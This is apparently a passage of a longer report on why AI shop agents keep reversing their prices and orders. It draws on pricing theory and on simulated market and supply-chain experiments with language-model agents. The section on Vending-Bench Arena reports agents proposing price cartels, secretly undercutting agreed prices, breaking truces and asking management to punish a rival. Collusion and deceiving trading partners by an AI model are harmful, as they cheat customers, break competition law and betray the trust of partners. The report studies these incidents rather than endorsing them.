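In theory, a seller who can commit should charge 250 and sell only to keen buyers, for an average profit of 150. A seller who cannot commit should ask 174 and then, if the buyer refuses, 123 in the next period. Discounted for the delay, the second price is worth 74, so the average profit is 0.6 × 174 + 0.4 × 74, or 134. Commitment should therefore raise profit by about 12%.

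In the experiment, sellers with commitment fixed all ten prices in advance, while the others chose a new price each period. Average profits were 29.50 with commitment and 26.90 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second version, where buyers rented the product one period at a time, commitment raised average profit by 14%, from 337 to 385, and the difference was statistically significant.

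When sellers could not commit, 72% of keen buyers delayed their purchases strategically, so the problem Coase described was real. But sellers who could commit often committed to poor prices. Only 16% of those selling outright kept the price consistently high. Another 40% committed to moving between a high and a low price, and the next most common pattern was a price that went up and down. Buyers knew the prices were fixed in advance but saw each one only when its period arrived, so they still had reason to wait for a cut.

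The benefit of committing to a decision depends on what customers expect, and a commitment they cannot see may not change their expectations. If a shopkeeper ends its discount codes and then restores them, customers learn to wait for the codes to return. The snack machine's profit curve does not include this cost.

### When holding on is worse

An agent that commits to its decisions keeps bad prices as well as good ones. If the snack machine's agent stops alternating between $2.50 and $3.50 and commits to one of them, it still loses $1 a day. Committing to either price therefore helps only if customers were waiting for the lower price or the switching disrupted the agent's orders. If the agent commits to a price more than 50 cents from the best one, it does worse than when it was switching.

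There is also evidence that an agent's past decisions influence its later ones. Huang and Zhang found that when nobody objected to an earlier moral verdict, models changed it much less often than they would have if they had answered afresh. In one test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's standing goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, in line with its earlier messages. With extended reasoning, it usually adopted the new goal.

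An agent can continue a mistake in its record even when another agent made it. When Menon and colleagues gave newer models the history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted from its goal, several drifted too, although they had kept to the goal without that history. In another test, when the goal changed from low emissions to profit, most models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks they had bought earlier.

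An agent's own summaries can mislead it in the same way. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a specific entry in the agent's summary. Most of those entries had no support in what the agent had observed. Successful agents follow their summaries too, so this doesn't show that summaries usually do harm. But an unsupported entry such as "restore the discount" could cause a reversal that nobody had asked for.

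Correct experience can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that relied on outdated experience from their own earlier task succeeded 46% of the time. When the researchers replaced that experience with a written history in which the agent checked its result, agents copied the check in 84% of runs and the success rate rose to 88%.

The objection therefore counts against making every decision permanent, but it allows commitments that depend on reasons. Huang and Zhang tested whether a written calculation would help Sonnet 4.6 keep correct answers and give up wrong ones. When users disputed an answer without offering their own, the model abandoned a correct calculation in 4% to 6% of replies and corrected a faulty one in 38% to 57%. However, it was still less likely to correct a wrong answer that came with a faulty calculation than one stated alone. On a new set of problems,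 it was unclear whether a calculation helped the model keep correct answers.

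## The view that much price changing is sensible

A seller with rivals may earn more by moving its price up and down than by keeping it still, so the reversals that the explanations so far treat as mistakes could be good strategy. Someone who sees only the prices could mistake that strategy for confusion. Airlines change their fares between New York City and San Francisco about 1.86 million times a year, or 5,000 times a day, according to a 2010 figure from The Economist cited in *Price Competition, Fluctuations and Welfare Guarantees* (Babaioff, Paes Leme and Sivan, 2014). A seller that does not yet know demand also has to charge different prices to learn about it.

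### Undercutting cycles

In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out that small changes to the standard models of competition could leave prices with no stable level. Sellers would keep undercutting each other, then raise their prices and start again, a pattern now called an *Edgeworth cycle*.

Babaioff and his co-authors give an example with two sellers, each with two identical items and no costs. A buyer values the first and second items at $5 each, the third at $3 and the fourth at $1. The buyer takes the cheapest items first and stops when the next one costs more than it is worth to them.

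As long as the rival charges more than about $1.50, a seller does best to charge slightly less and sell both its items. Below that point, two sales bring in less than $3. The seller can earn $3 by raising its price to $3 and selling one item, because the buyer still wants a third item after taking the rival's two. The rival then raises its own price to just under $3, and the cuts begin again. The cycle repeats forever, even though demand, costs and stock never change.

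Each of these reversals is warranted because it responds to a price the rival has just posted. However, the sellers in this model look only one move ahead. A more patient seller might do better by not starting the next round of cuts, so the model shows only that cycling can be reasonable in the short run.

### Sales at random

Hal Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980) gives a reason for shops to choose prices at random. Some customers compare prices and buy from the cheapest shop, while others buy wherever they happen to be. A shop would like to charge a high price to customers who don't compare, and still undercut its rivals for those who do. If it always charged the same price, a rival could charge a cent less and take the customers who compare.

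Suppose two snack machines, each with a unit cost of $1, compete for eight customers a day who will pay up to $4. Two customers always use the first machine, two always use the second, and four buy from the cheaper one. A machine that charges $4 always sells to its two regulars, so it earns at least $6 a day. At $2 it would have to sell to all four customers who compare prices, as well as its regulars, to earn the same. Any price below $2 therefore earns less than $4 would.

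In equilibrium, each machine draws a new price between $2 and $4 every day. The chance that its margin is below m dollars is 1.5 − 1.5/m, so half its prices are below $2.50. Every price in the range earns an average of $6 a day, and the rival cannot predict which price to undercut.

A machine following this plan would look very unstable. The second of three independent draws is the highest or lowest two times in three, so the price would change direction on about 67% of days, compared with 56% for the snack seller who mistook random variation in sales for changes in demand. But the machine never reverses a decision, because it chose the odds of each price, and those stay the same.

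Babaioff and his co-authors doubt that many real sellers behave this way. Drawing each price independently produces frequent large changes. In the markets they discuss, each price tends to stay close to the previous one, which fits an undercutting cycle better.

### The Munich experiments

In October 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published *How language model agents reshape price competition*, which reports experiments with language-model agents competing on price. In the experimental market, identical goods cost 0.10 to supply, and customers buy 1,000 units per period at any price up to 0.36. The cheapest seller gets all the sales, and sellers that tie for the lowest price share them.

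The market has 21 possible prices, spaced 0.013 apart. When two sellers charge the same price, k steps above cost, a seller that cuts its price by one step changes its profit from k/2 to k − 1, in units of 13. The cut therefore raises profit whenever k is greater than 2, and standard theory predicts that prices will fall to 0.126 or less.

The team built two main kinds of agent, both using Gemini 3 Flash:

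- The *raw-history agent* posts one price every period. It sees up to 100 past periods in full, including its rival's prices, and rewrites a set of notes each time.
- The *summary agent* sees how each of its own prices has performed but not what its rival charged. Every 25 periods it issues a probability for each of the 21 prices, and a program draws the actual prices from that distribution.

The second agent's price can change every period for 25 periods without the agent making any decisions, so a price log would be a poor guide to what it decides.

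When two raw-history agents competed, prices stayed high, and customers kept 15% of the gap between the most they would pay and what the goods cost. With two summary agents, customers kept 95%. Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggested that the high prices came from the information the agents received. Asking the agents for a distribution instead of a single price left prices high, while hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the markup over the competitive level. Each variant had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

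The most interesting price movements came from pairing a raw-history agent with a summary agent that issued a new distribution every period. In one run where each agent could see the other's price, both moved to the top of the range after about 45 periods of low, volatile prices. The raw-history agent charged 0.36 in every one of the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched it in two-thirds of those periods and charged 0.347 in the rest.

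The agent earned 130 per period when it shared the market at a price of 0.36, and 247 when it took the whole market at 0.347. A price cut of less than 4% therefore raised its profit by 90%, even though in a price chart the agent looks unable to choose between two nearly identical prices.

The agent's moves back up to 0.36 are harder to defend. They lowered its average profit to about 169 per period. Its rival never responded to the cuts, so the agent could apparently have earned 247 per period by staying at 0.347. Returning to 0.36 made sense only if constant undercutting would have led the rival to cut its price too. One run is not enough to show whether it would have, and Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the agents were playing their best strategies.

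In another run, the summary agent could not see its rival's price. The raw-history agent repeatedly set a high price, and the summary agent learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The summary agent priced below its rival in about three-quarters of the last 100 periods and earned 71% of the profit. The raw-history agent occasionally cut its price below the summary agent's to win back customers, then raised it again. The team calls this pattern *anchor-and-harvest*, in which one agent holds or restores a high price, the anchor, and a lower price captures the demand beneath it.

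The same kind of agent can also settle on a price in one run and keep changing it in another. With three raw-history agents, the market price repeatedly fell almost to cost and then jumped back up, much like an Edgeworth cycle. With four, prices swung early on, but all four agents charged 0.36 from period 74 onward. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, which is not enough to tell how common either pattern is.

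### A simple rule behind the summary agent

The summary agent also did well against four conventional learning algorithms, earning 71% to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 periods. It did this mostly by charging less than algorithms that were still slowly learning the market. To find out how, the team looked for a simple rule that would reproduce its choices. At each decision, their rule works as follows:

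1. It gives each price a score of v − b × max(0, k − m). Here v is the price's profit so far, weighted toward recent periods, k is its position in the list of 21, m is the position of the price charged most often in the last block, and b sets how strongly the rule avoids higher prices.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities, favoring high scores, and adds a small chance of trying prices a few steps above m.
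3. It mixes these probabilities with a record of the prices the agent has recently charged. The weight on that record is the rule's inertia.

The full rule also penalizes prices that failed to sell, but the fitted penalty was close to zero. With inertia of 70%, for example, an agent whose recent prices averaged 0.20 and whose search favored prices averaging 0.16 would move to an average of 0.188, which is 30% of the way to the lower figure.

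When the rule took the agent's place against the same opponents, it ended closer to the agent's final price than any alternative rule did. The rule needed inertia to resemble the agent, because without it the rule undercut the learning algorithms in 81% of late periods, compared with 59% for the agent. The agent moved its average price by a full step or more in only 22% of blocks.

This is some evidence against the idea that nothing holds an agent to its decisions, although the agent's instructions included its previous distribution and notes, which may have caused some of the inertia. The rule also weakens the case that profitable price changes are strategic, because it contains no model of the rival and only moves toward whatever has recently been profitable. The rule does not describe the raw-history agent, whose anchoring seems to depend on how it expects its rival to respond.

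### Broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena is a messier example. Its agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026 the competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Manton Reece.

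Сизов (2026) recounts in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that it cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5.

Both cuts were reasonable ways to win sales. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. Opus 5 also had clear evidence that something had changed, because a machine that averages eight sales a day will sell nothing by chance on only about one day in 3,000. An observer who saw neither the emails nor the rival's price would see only an agent that had agreed to one price and then charged a cent less.

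Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* records that, in earlier Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 considered fixing prices with a rival because "we're both getting squeezed by penny wars".

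It is less clear that breaking truces was profitable. TechRepublic presents $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the average of five runs in which Opus 5 had no rivals. In the Arena round of 24 July, Sol came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5, which broke the most agreements, therefore came second. We can't tell from the final balances whether it would have done worse by keeping them.

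A profitable strategy may also be illegal. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs.

### Telling strategy from thrashing

The reasons for moving a price leave different traces.

| Cause | Typical price record | If the rivals leave |
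|---|---|---|
| Undercutting cycle | Small cuts just below a rival's price, then a large rise | Stops |
| Random sales | Frequent changes of all sizes, unrelated to the previous price | Stops |
| Price test | A few changes planned in advance | Continues until the test ends |
| Thrashing | No fixed pattern | Usually continues |

An observer can check whether an agent is responding to a rival by comparing how often the agent changes its price when the rival has just changed its own and when it hasn't. Finding a rival's price change before each of the agent's changes is weak evidence, because in a busy market a rival will nearly always have changed its price recently. In a simulation, the designers can rerun the same day with the rival's price fixed to see whether the agent still changes its price.

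A price change made in response to a rival can still be a bad one. In Rawat's example, two sellers both normally charge 4. If one drops to 2, the other earns 12.5 by charging 3.5, but only 8 by matching the cut. Anyone judging the agent should therefore compare its profit with what a steady price would have earned over a whole cycle, because a cut that wins every customer at first may later start a price war.

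Notes an agent writes before a price change can show whether it planned the change. In the Munich experiments, the raw-history agent mentioned concerns such as avoiding a price war or restoring a high price in 94% of its notes, compared with 34% for the summary agent. These notes may not reflect the real reason for the choice, so an observer still has to check whether the next prices followed the plan. For random sales, the plan should state the odds, and a program should make the random draw.

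The most revealing test is to compare how often an agent reverses its prices with and without rivals. Andon Labs could do this because it already runs the same models alone and in the Arena. If an agent reverses just as often when alone, and is not running a planned test or responding to changes in demand or costs, competition is not the cause. The small DeepSeek model that settled near a monopolist's best price has already passed a simple version of this test.

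### Reversals that rivalry cannot explain

Claudius's discount codes fail these tests. Anthropic mentions no rival's move that prompted Claudius to bring them back, and Claudius's only stated plan was to end them. Claudius also ignored the closest thing it had to a competitor, the staff fridge, which had free Coke Zero. An agent playing strategically against rivals should have responded to the fridge first.

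A better defense of the quotes Claudius lowered on request is that a seller can profit by giving discounts only to people who would not otherwise buy. If the snack machine could charge its usual $3 to eight customers and $2 to four more who would buy only at the lower price, its daily profit would rise from $16 to $20. If all twelve paid $2, profit would fall to $12. But nothing suggests that Claudius was limiting its discounts to customers who would not otherwise have bought.

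Gemini had three rivals in the merchandise contest, but it dropped its flower design because of the viewers, not because a competitor had changed anything. Pairs of small models switched back and forth in step, which showed that having another player in the game does not make alternation strategic.

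## Whether a correct model stops the swings

If someone tells the snack machine's agent its unit cost and its demand curve, the agent can work out that $3 is the best price. After that, neither a slow day nor a complaint is a reason to change it. Most of the reversals should then stop if they happened because the agent didn't know costs and demand, but many should continue if they happened because it misreads noise or because nothing holds it to its decisions.

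The results of Project Vend don't show which of these predictions is right, because Anthropic changed many other things when it started showing Claudius its purchase costs. Several groups have since run controlled experiments, which differ in how much the researchers told the agents. Some agents knew only their own costs, some also had a rough forecast, and some knew exactly how likely each level of demand was.

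### Agents that knew only their costs

In Bazaar, the simulated market that Ahmed and colleagues described in August 2026, the agent sells a product with three features, each available at five levels, which makes 125 versions. The market has 24 customers. In each of about 80 rounds, the agent offers every customer one version at one price. It competes with three simple programs, each of which can supply one of the features cheaply. Each customer takes the offer whose value to them exceeds its price by the most.

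The researchers told the agent what each version cost it and how customers choose, but not how much any customer valued any feature. After each auction, the agent learned who won, with which version and at what price. The rules did not allow offers below cost, so no agent could sell at a loss as Claudius did with the metal cubes.

The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning, earned an average of $2,976, or 32% of what a seller could have earned with full knowledge of customers and rivals. Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm that chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, earned $1,426 without a language model. Six of the models earned less than that at their default settings.

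Opus 4.6 gave up more profit by charging its customers too little ($3,628) than by losing customers it could have served at a profit ($2,678). A seller can use its costs to work out the lowest price worth charging, but not how much more a satisfied customer would have paid.

Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers changed their preferences without announcement. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had improved fastest until then, ended up winning a share of these customers about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had stopped improving sooner, ended 3 points above its earlier peak.

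Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an example of an agent that failed to adjust. It had won one customer 29 times in a row with the same version at $85, and in its notes it described this strategy as "permanently locked-in". When the offer failed, it treated the loss as an anomaly and cut the price by $1. Later it decided that its competitors must have lower costs. It did not win that customer again in the remaining 35 rounds.

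In this market, a single loss with an unchanged offer showed that the customer's preferences had changed, although a shopkeeper should usually ignore one bad day after 29 good ones. Customers choose by a fixed rule, and the three rival programs had reached their lowest prices long before, because they lower their prices after every loss until they make only $1 a sale. The agent did not know how its rivals set prices, so it could not have been certain that preferences had changed. Still, it mistook a real change for chance, which is the opposite of chasing noise. A better idea of how much its market varied by chance would have helped it avoid both mistakes.

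GPT-5.3 kept changing its offer to another customer after the shift. It switched among three versions that each had a single feature, and in five runs it never tried the mixture that would have won. This is the closest thing to thrashing that Ahmed and colleagues describe, and it fits the view that an agent without a demand model keeps moving between a few familiar options. But they did not count reversals, and they give just as much evidence of agents that changed too little.

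Sticking to an offer could also be profitable. Opus 4.6 earned the most of any model, and after 30 rounds its notes were a list of offers under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE ANYTHING". However, it ended 12 points below its peak with the customers whose preferences changed. In a smaller test, where rivals had the advantage with two-thirds of the customers, it earned the least of three models.

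### Agents that knew something about demand

Orders give a cleaner test than prices, because theory predicts how much steadier they should become when a seller knows demand. Under a standard stock rule, a seller orders enough each day to bring stock, including goods on the way, back up to a target. Suppose the snack machine's deliveries take four days and its agent knows that sales average 8 a day. The agent's target never moves, so each day it orders what it sold the day before, and its orders vary as much as its sales do.

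An agent that does not know average sales has to estimate them. Suppose it moves its forecast 20% of the way toward the latest sales each day and aims to hold five days' worth of forecast sales. If it sells 5 snacks instead of the 8 it forecast, its forecast falls by 0.6 and its target stock by 3. It then orders 2 snacks, while an agent that knew the average would order 5.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much forecasting from recent sales increases the variance of orders. If the stock target covers θ days of forecast sales and the forecast gives a weight of λ to the latest day, the variance of orders is 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ) times the variance of sales. With θ = 5 and λ = 0.2, the ratio is 4.1. An agent that knows average demand can set λ to zero, which lowers the ratio to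 1. Not knowing demand could therefore quadruple the variance of orders even if the agent made no other mistake. Some of that variation is sensible, since a seller who suspects that demand has changed should give recent sales some weight.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna (not the shop agent Luna). Four agents running on the same model played a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Each agent knew its costs, its stock and its history for the last six periods. The retailer also saw a range for the next period's demand. Demand averaged 12 units per period.

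The variance of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand. For a stock rule that estimated demand with the same 20% weight, the ratio was 6 to 7. The formula gives a ratio of only 3.3 for this game, so some of the rule's variation probably came from building up stock at the start.

Much of the models' extra variation came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, compared with 17% for the stock rule. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, changing direction five times. The models may have copied this pattern from real shops, which often order in bulk because every delivery has a fixed charge. This game had no such charge, but the models still had little reason to stop, since storing a unit cost $1 per period and missing a sale cost the retailer $20.

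In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the retailer knew that customers were equally likely to want any number of units from zero to eight, but the three firms above it did not. The researchers varied the agents' attitudes to risk while keeping the retailer's knowledge of demand the same. The variance of the retailer's orders was 0.93 times that of demand when the agents were risk-neutral, and 6.1 times when they were cautious and put avoiding shortages first.

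In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) gave the agent running each firm in the chain the distribution of demand. They also gave each agent its costs, the delays, its stock, the goods it had on order and its own record for every past day. They used recent models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol), all set to low reasoning effort. In normal weather, the agents' orders varied less than demand at every stage of the chain. Croson and Donohue's players also knew the distribution of demand, but their orders swung widely.

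| Experiment | What the retailer knew about demand | Variance of its orders relative to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Amar, small models | Past orders and a range for the next period | 7 to 25 |
| Amar, stock rule | Past orders | 6 to 7 |
| Wang and colleagues, cautious agents | Exact distribution | 6.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, neutral agents | Exact distribution | 0.93 |
| Joo and colleagues, recent models | Exact distribution | Below 1 |

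This pattern fits the prediction that knowing demand removes most of the swing, at least when nobody has told the agent to be cautious. But the experiments also differed in their models, instructions and game lengths, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from knowing demand.

Steady orders can also be expensive. In normal weather, Terra's chain cost 4% more to run than one using a stock rule with a fixed target, Sol's 16%, Opus's 44% and Sonnet's 77%. Opus and Sonnet lost money mainly by holding more stock than they needed.

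### When the news is uncertain

Joo and colleagues then added a typhoon that might close the port supplying one of the firms, an importer. On day 11, a warning gave the accurate probability of a three-day closure, 50%. On day 15, an update gave the new accurate probability, either 70% or 30%.

The importer needs about four units a day, so it would lose 12 units in a three-day closure. If the chance of a closure is 50%, the expected loss is six units. A simple benchmark is to raise the importer's target stock by the expected loss, although a buffer half that size did slightly better in simulations. When the update pointed toward a closure, Terra's chain ordered about as much extra stock as the benchmark chain, Sol's nearly twice as much, Sonnet's more than twice as much and Opus's more than three times as much. In the Sol, Sonnet and Opus chains, the retailers and wholesalers also stocked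 up, although the port did not supply them directly.

On average, the warning raised the cost of all four chains. Costs rose for Opus and Sonnet in all ten sequences of customer demand tested, while the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. A seller that weighed the warning correctly would never do worse on average, because it could always ignore the warning. Opus and Sonnet did worse when the warning was added to their information about cost, demand and risk, even though all of it was accurate.

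Telling an agent about outstanding orders does not guarantee that it will allow for them. Every agent's instructions included the amount of stock on its way, but Sonnet also made poor use of this number. When deciding what to order, Terra's agents counted 69% to 90% of that stock, while Sonnet's counted 27% at most. At two of the four firms, Sonnet tended to order more when more was already coming. In the four days from the announcement of a closure until the port reopened, its chain ordered 31 more units than it had in the same closure without a warning. The other three chains ordered less with the warning than without it.

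### Different orders from the same facts

In experiments published in May 2026, Long and colleagues had language-model agents play the beer game, a supply-chain exercise in which human players order far too much. The agents knew their costs, delivery times and stock, but not the distribution of demand. They ran the game 30 times for each model with the same customers and instructions. The standard deviation of total cost was 26% of the average for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's orders differed more between runs at the factory than at the retailer, and more in later weeks than in earlier ones.

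Orders still differed between runs when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused the differences. A mathematical model in the same paper suggests how they arise. Under the stock rule, today's order equals yesterday's sales plus any change in the target. If the agent chooses a slightly higher target one day for no reason, it orders a few extra units and then leaves them off the next order.

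Suppose the snack machine's agent knows average demand exactly, but its target varies at random with a standard deviation of two snacks. Daily sales have a variance of 8. The random changes add twice the target's variance, or another 8, which doubles the variance of orders. Each time the agent orders extra and then cuts back, it makes a small unwarranted reversal that knowing more about demand would not prevent.

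Orders still varied widely between runs when Long and colleagues had the model make each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, which ought to cancel out random variation. They conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy. Near-ties could also contribute. If a model is almost evenly split between ordering 8 cases and 12, the most common answer can change from run to run even with 100 answers, and the delays in the chain then magnify the difference.

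Amar found similar differences in a more recent model, GPT-6 Luna, which played the same three demand sequences twice. Each game included a fire at the supplier's plant, and none had technical failures. For one sequence, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of demand in the first game and 134 times in the second. A single run of an AI shop is therefore weak evidence of how steady the agent is.

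Some of the apparent decisions in Amar's first round of games were technical failures. DeepSeek returned no usable answer on 22 of its 288 calls, and the software treated each failure as an order for zero units. Failures like these are the first thing to rule out when a shop's records show an unexplained swing.

A model can also choose good orders for a single day and still cause swings when deliveries take time. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave five older models a description of the newsvendor problem and a record of their own earlier rounds. It scored how strongly their orders stuck to average demand, where 0 means the best order and 1 means ordering the average. GPT-4o scored about 1 and GPT-4.1 about 0.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias. Yet Gemini had the largest swings of the five in the beer game. The models chased the previous day's demand less than people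 do, which counts against misread noise as the main cause of their swings.

### What steadied the agents

When Long and colleagues told the agent at every firm what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 7% for Qwen-3 4B. A five-week history with an analysis of its volatility helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, even more, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone.

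Information also had mixed effects in other experiments. When Wang and colleagues let each firm see its supplier's stock and backlog, the variance of the manufacturer's orders fell from 109 to 6 times that of demand for neutral agents. For agents willing to take risks, the variance of the retailer's orders rose from 1.5 to 2.4 times that of demand. Sharing information also reduced the swings in Zhao and colleagues' beer game, but GPT-4o began to copy its partners.

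A spending limit cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, more than telling them customer demand did. With the limit in place, also telling them current customer demand cut costs by another 14% for Llama but by less than 1% for GPT-5 mini.

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games. One shared model played all four firms, and the training favored decisions that led to lower costs than the same firm had in other games. The researchers varied demand at random during training, then tested the model on the beer game's usual demand pattern of four cases a week followed by eight.

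| Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of average | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Training one shared model | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The trained agents received no extra facts during the test but had learned to make better use of the ones they had, so they had previously lacked skill as well as information. The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than it had with no training.

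The spending limit also depends on knowledge, but whoever sets the limit needs it, rather than the agent. Long and colleagues set the limit at twice total customer demand, which a real shop could do only if it had a good idea of its future sales. A limit that is too low would keep the agent from responding to a genuine rise in demand.

### More reasoning and stronger models

In Bazaar, extra reasoning raised profits, in some cases enormously.

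| Model | Average profit at default setting | With the most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $266 | $1,936 |
| GPT-5.5 | $941 | $2,693 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,769 | $2,976 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $1,001 | $1,492 |

GPT-5.4 had the largest proportional gain in profit, about sevenfold, partly because it does no extended reasoning by default. At high effort, it became much better at finding versions that customers wanted, and the profit it gave up by losing auctions fell from $7,703 to $1,570. Reasoning helped less with pricing, and the profit it gave up by charging too little rose from $3,054 to $5,058 because it had many more customers to undercharge.

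Newer models did not always earn more. Opus 4.7 earned half as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, even at the highest level of reasoning tested. Ahmed and colleagues also found no simple link between how much a model wrote and how much it earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most successful models, kept notes about a third as long as those of Opus 4.6.

Results from ordering tasks are similar. In Zhao and colleagues' newsvendor test, a prompt that encouraged slower, more reflective thinking cut Qwen 2.5's pull toward average demand from 0.70 to 0.26. In the beer game, GPT-5 mini's costs were 70% lower than those of GPT-4o mini, which lacks its reasoning ability. But Qwen-3 4B, with only 4 billion parameters, did better than either.

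The recent models in the typhoon experiment have no simple ranking. Opus 5.5, the stronger of the two Claude models, stocked up more than Sonnet 5.5 during the warning but lost less money. GPT-6.2 Sol reacted more strongly than GPT-6.1 Terra. All four ran at low effort, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would have restrained them. None of these studies measures whether reasoning makes an agent reverse itself less often. In principle, it could make reversals more frequent by giving the agent more chances to abandon a good decision.

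### The missing experiment

Knowing the distribution of demand probably removes much of the ordinary swing in orders, and knowing costs keeps a seller from unknowingly charging less than it paid. Neither stops an agent from overreacting to an uncertain warning or keeping an offer that no longer works. Agents can also vary their orders at random even when demand is constant. Training and limits on spending have reduced the differences between runs, while more reasoning has mainly been shown to raise profit.

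This evidence is only indirectly relevant to an AI shopkeeper that keeps changing its prices. Most of it concerns orders, and none of these studies counted how often an agent reversed its decisions. Long and colleagues came closest with a test that first hid customer demand and then showed it, but they measured the effect on costs.

A direct test would run the same agent at the snack machine under four conditions: knowing neither the unit cost nor the demand line, knowing only the cost, knowing only the demand line, and knowing both. All four conditions would use the same model, instructions and memory, with the same customers arriving each day and willing to pay the same maximum prices. Over 60 days, the designers would count the reversals that a seller with a sound statistical model and the same information would not have made.

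If ignorance is the main cause, the agent that knows its costs and demand should almost never reverse its price. Any remaining reversals would help distinguish the other explanations. Price cuts after slow days would suggest that the agent was mistaking random dips in sales for falling demand. Cuts after complaints, or without any trigger, would suggest that nothing made it stick to its decision.

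The test should also detect agents that are steady only because they never react. Partway through, it could raise the unit cost from $1 to $1.40 and notify the agents that know their costs. An agent that knows both its costs and demand should then raise its price to $3.20 and keep it there.

The experiment would need many more runs than the three per condition in Amar's pilot. If the uninformed agent averaged ten unwarranted reversals per run, with a standard deviation of five, the designers would need about 44 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to seven. This need not be expensive with small models, since Amar's entire pilot cost less than $1 in fees.

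## How often a seller who is still learning should change the price

Some of the price changes in an AI shopkeeper's record may come from learning about demand, so anyone judging the record needs to know how many changes learning takes. In a stable market, a seller that starts with a short list of possible demand curves needs very few. A seller that starts out knowing less needs more changes, and one whose customers keep changing must keep testing prices for as long as it is in business.

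### Learning from a short list

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2017), in *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation*, studied a seller who knows that the true demand curve is one of a finite list but not which one. The seller may change its price at most m times in T periods. Their policy limits regret to the order of log T with one change and log(log T) with two, taking one more logarithm for each additional change.

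The policy works in phases, each much longer than the last. With two changes, there are three phases:

1. For a multiple of log(log T) periods, the seller charges a price at which the curves on the list predict different sales.
2. It picks the curve that fits those sales best and charges that curve's best price for a multiple of log T periods.
3. It picks again, using the new sales, and keeps the resulting price until the end.

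This works because the chance of picking the wrong curve shrinks exponentially as a phase gets longer. After a first phase of log(log T) periods, in suitable units, the chance is about 1/log T. A wrong pick loses money for the log T periods of the second phase, so the expected loss is about one period's revenue. The second phase cuts the chance of error to about 1/T, so the expected loss over the remaining T periods is again about one period's revenue. Most of the regret therefore comes from the short first phase, and each extra price change lets the seller shorten that phase further.

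| Selling periods | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

These figures show only how regret grows. The dollars the seller loses also depend on how easily sales distinguish the curves. With three changes, the figure stays below 1 up to about three million periods, or more than 8,000 years if each period is a day, so any realistic shop needs at most three changes to keep regret at a constant order. The snack seller described earlier, which looked only at yesterday's sales, changed its price about 13 times a month.

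Cheung and colleagues also used the policy at Groupon, an online marketplace for daily deals, where they allowed one price change per deal. The opening price applied while the first bookings came in, and could then change once for the rest of the deal. They report a "significant impact on revenue and bookings". The effect on revenue is more informative, because any price cut should bring in more bookings. The study shows that a seller can use such a restrictive rule with real customers. It is weaker evidence about a shop that sells the same snack for years, because demand has little time to shift during a short deal.

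### Eight days at $4

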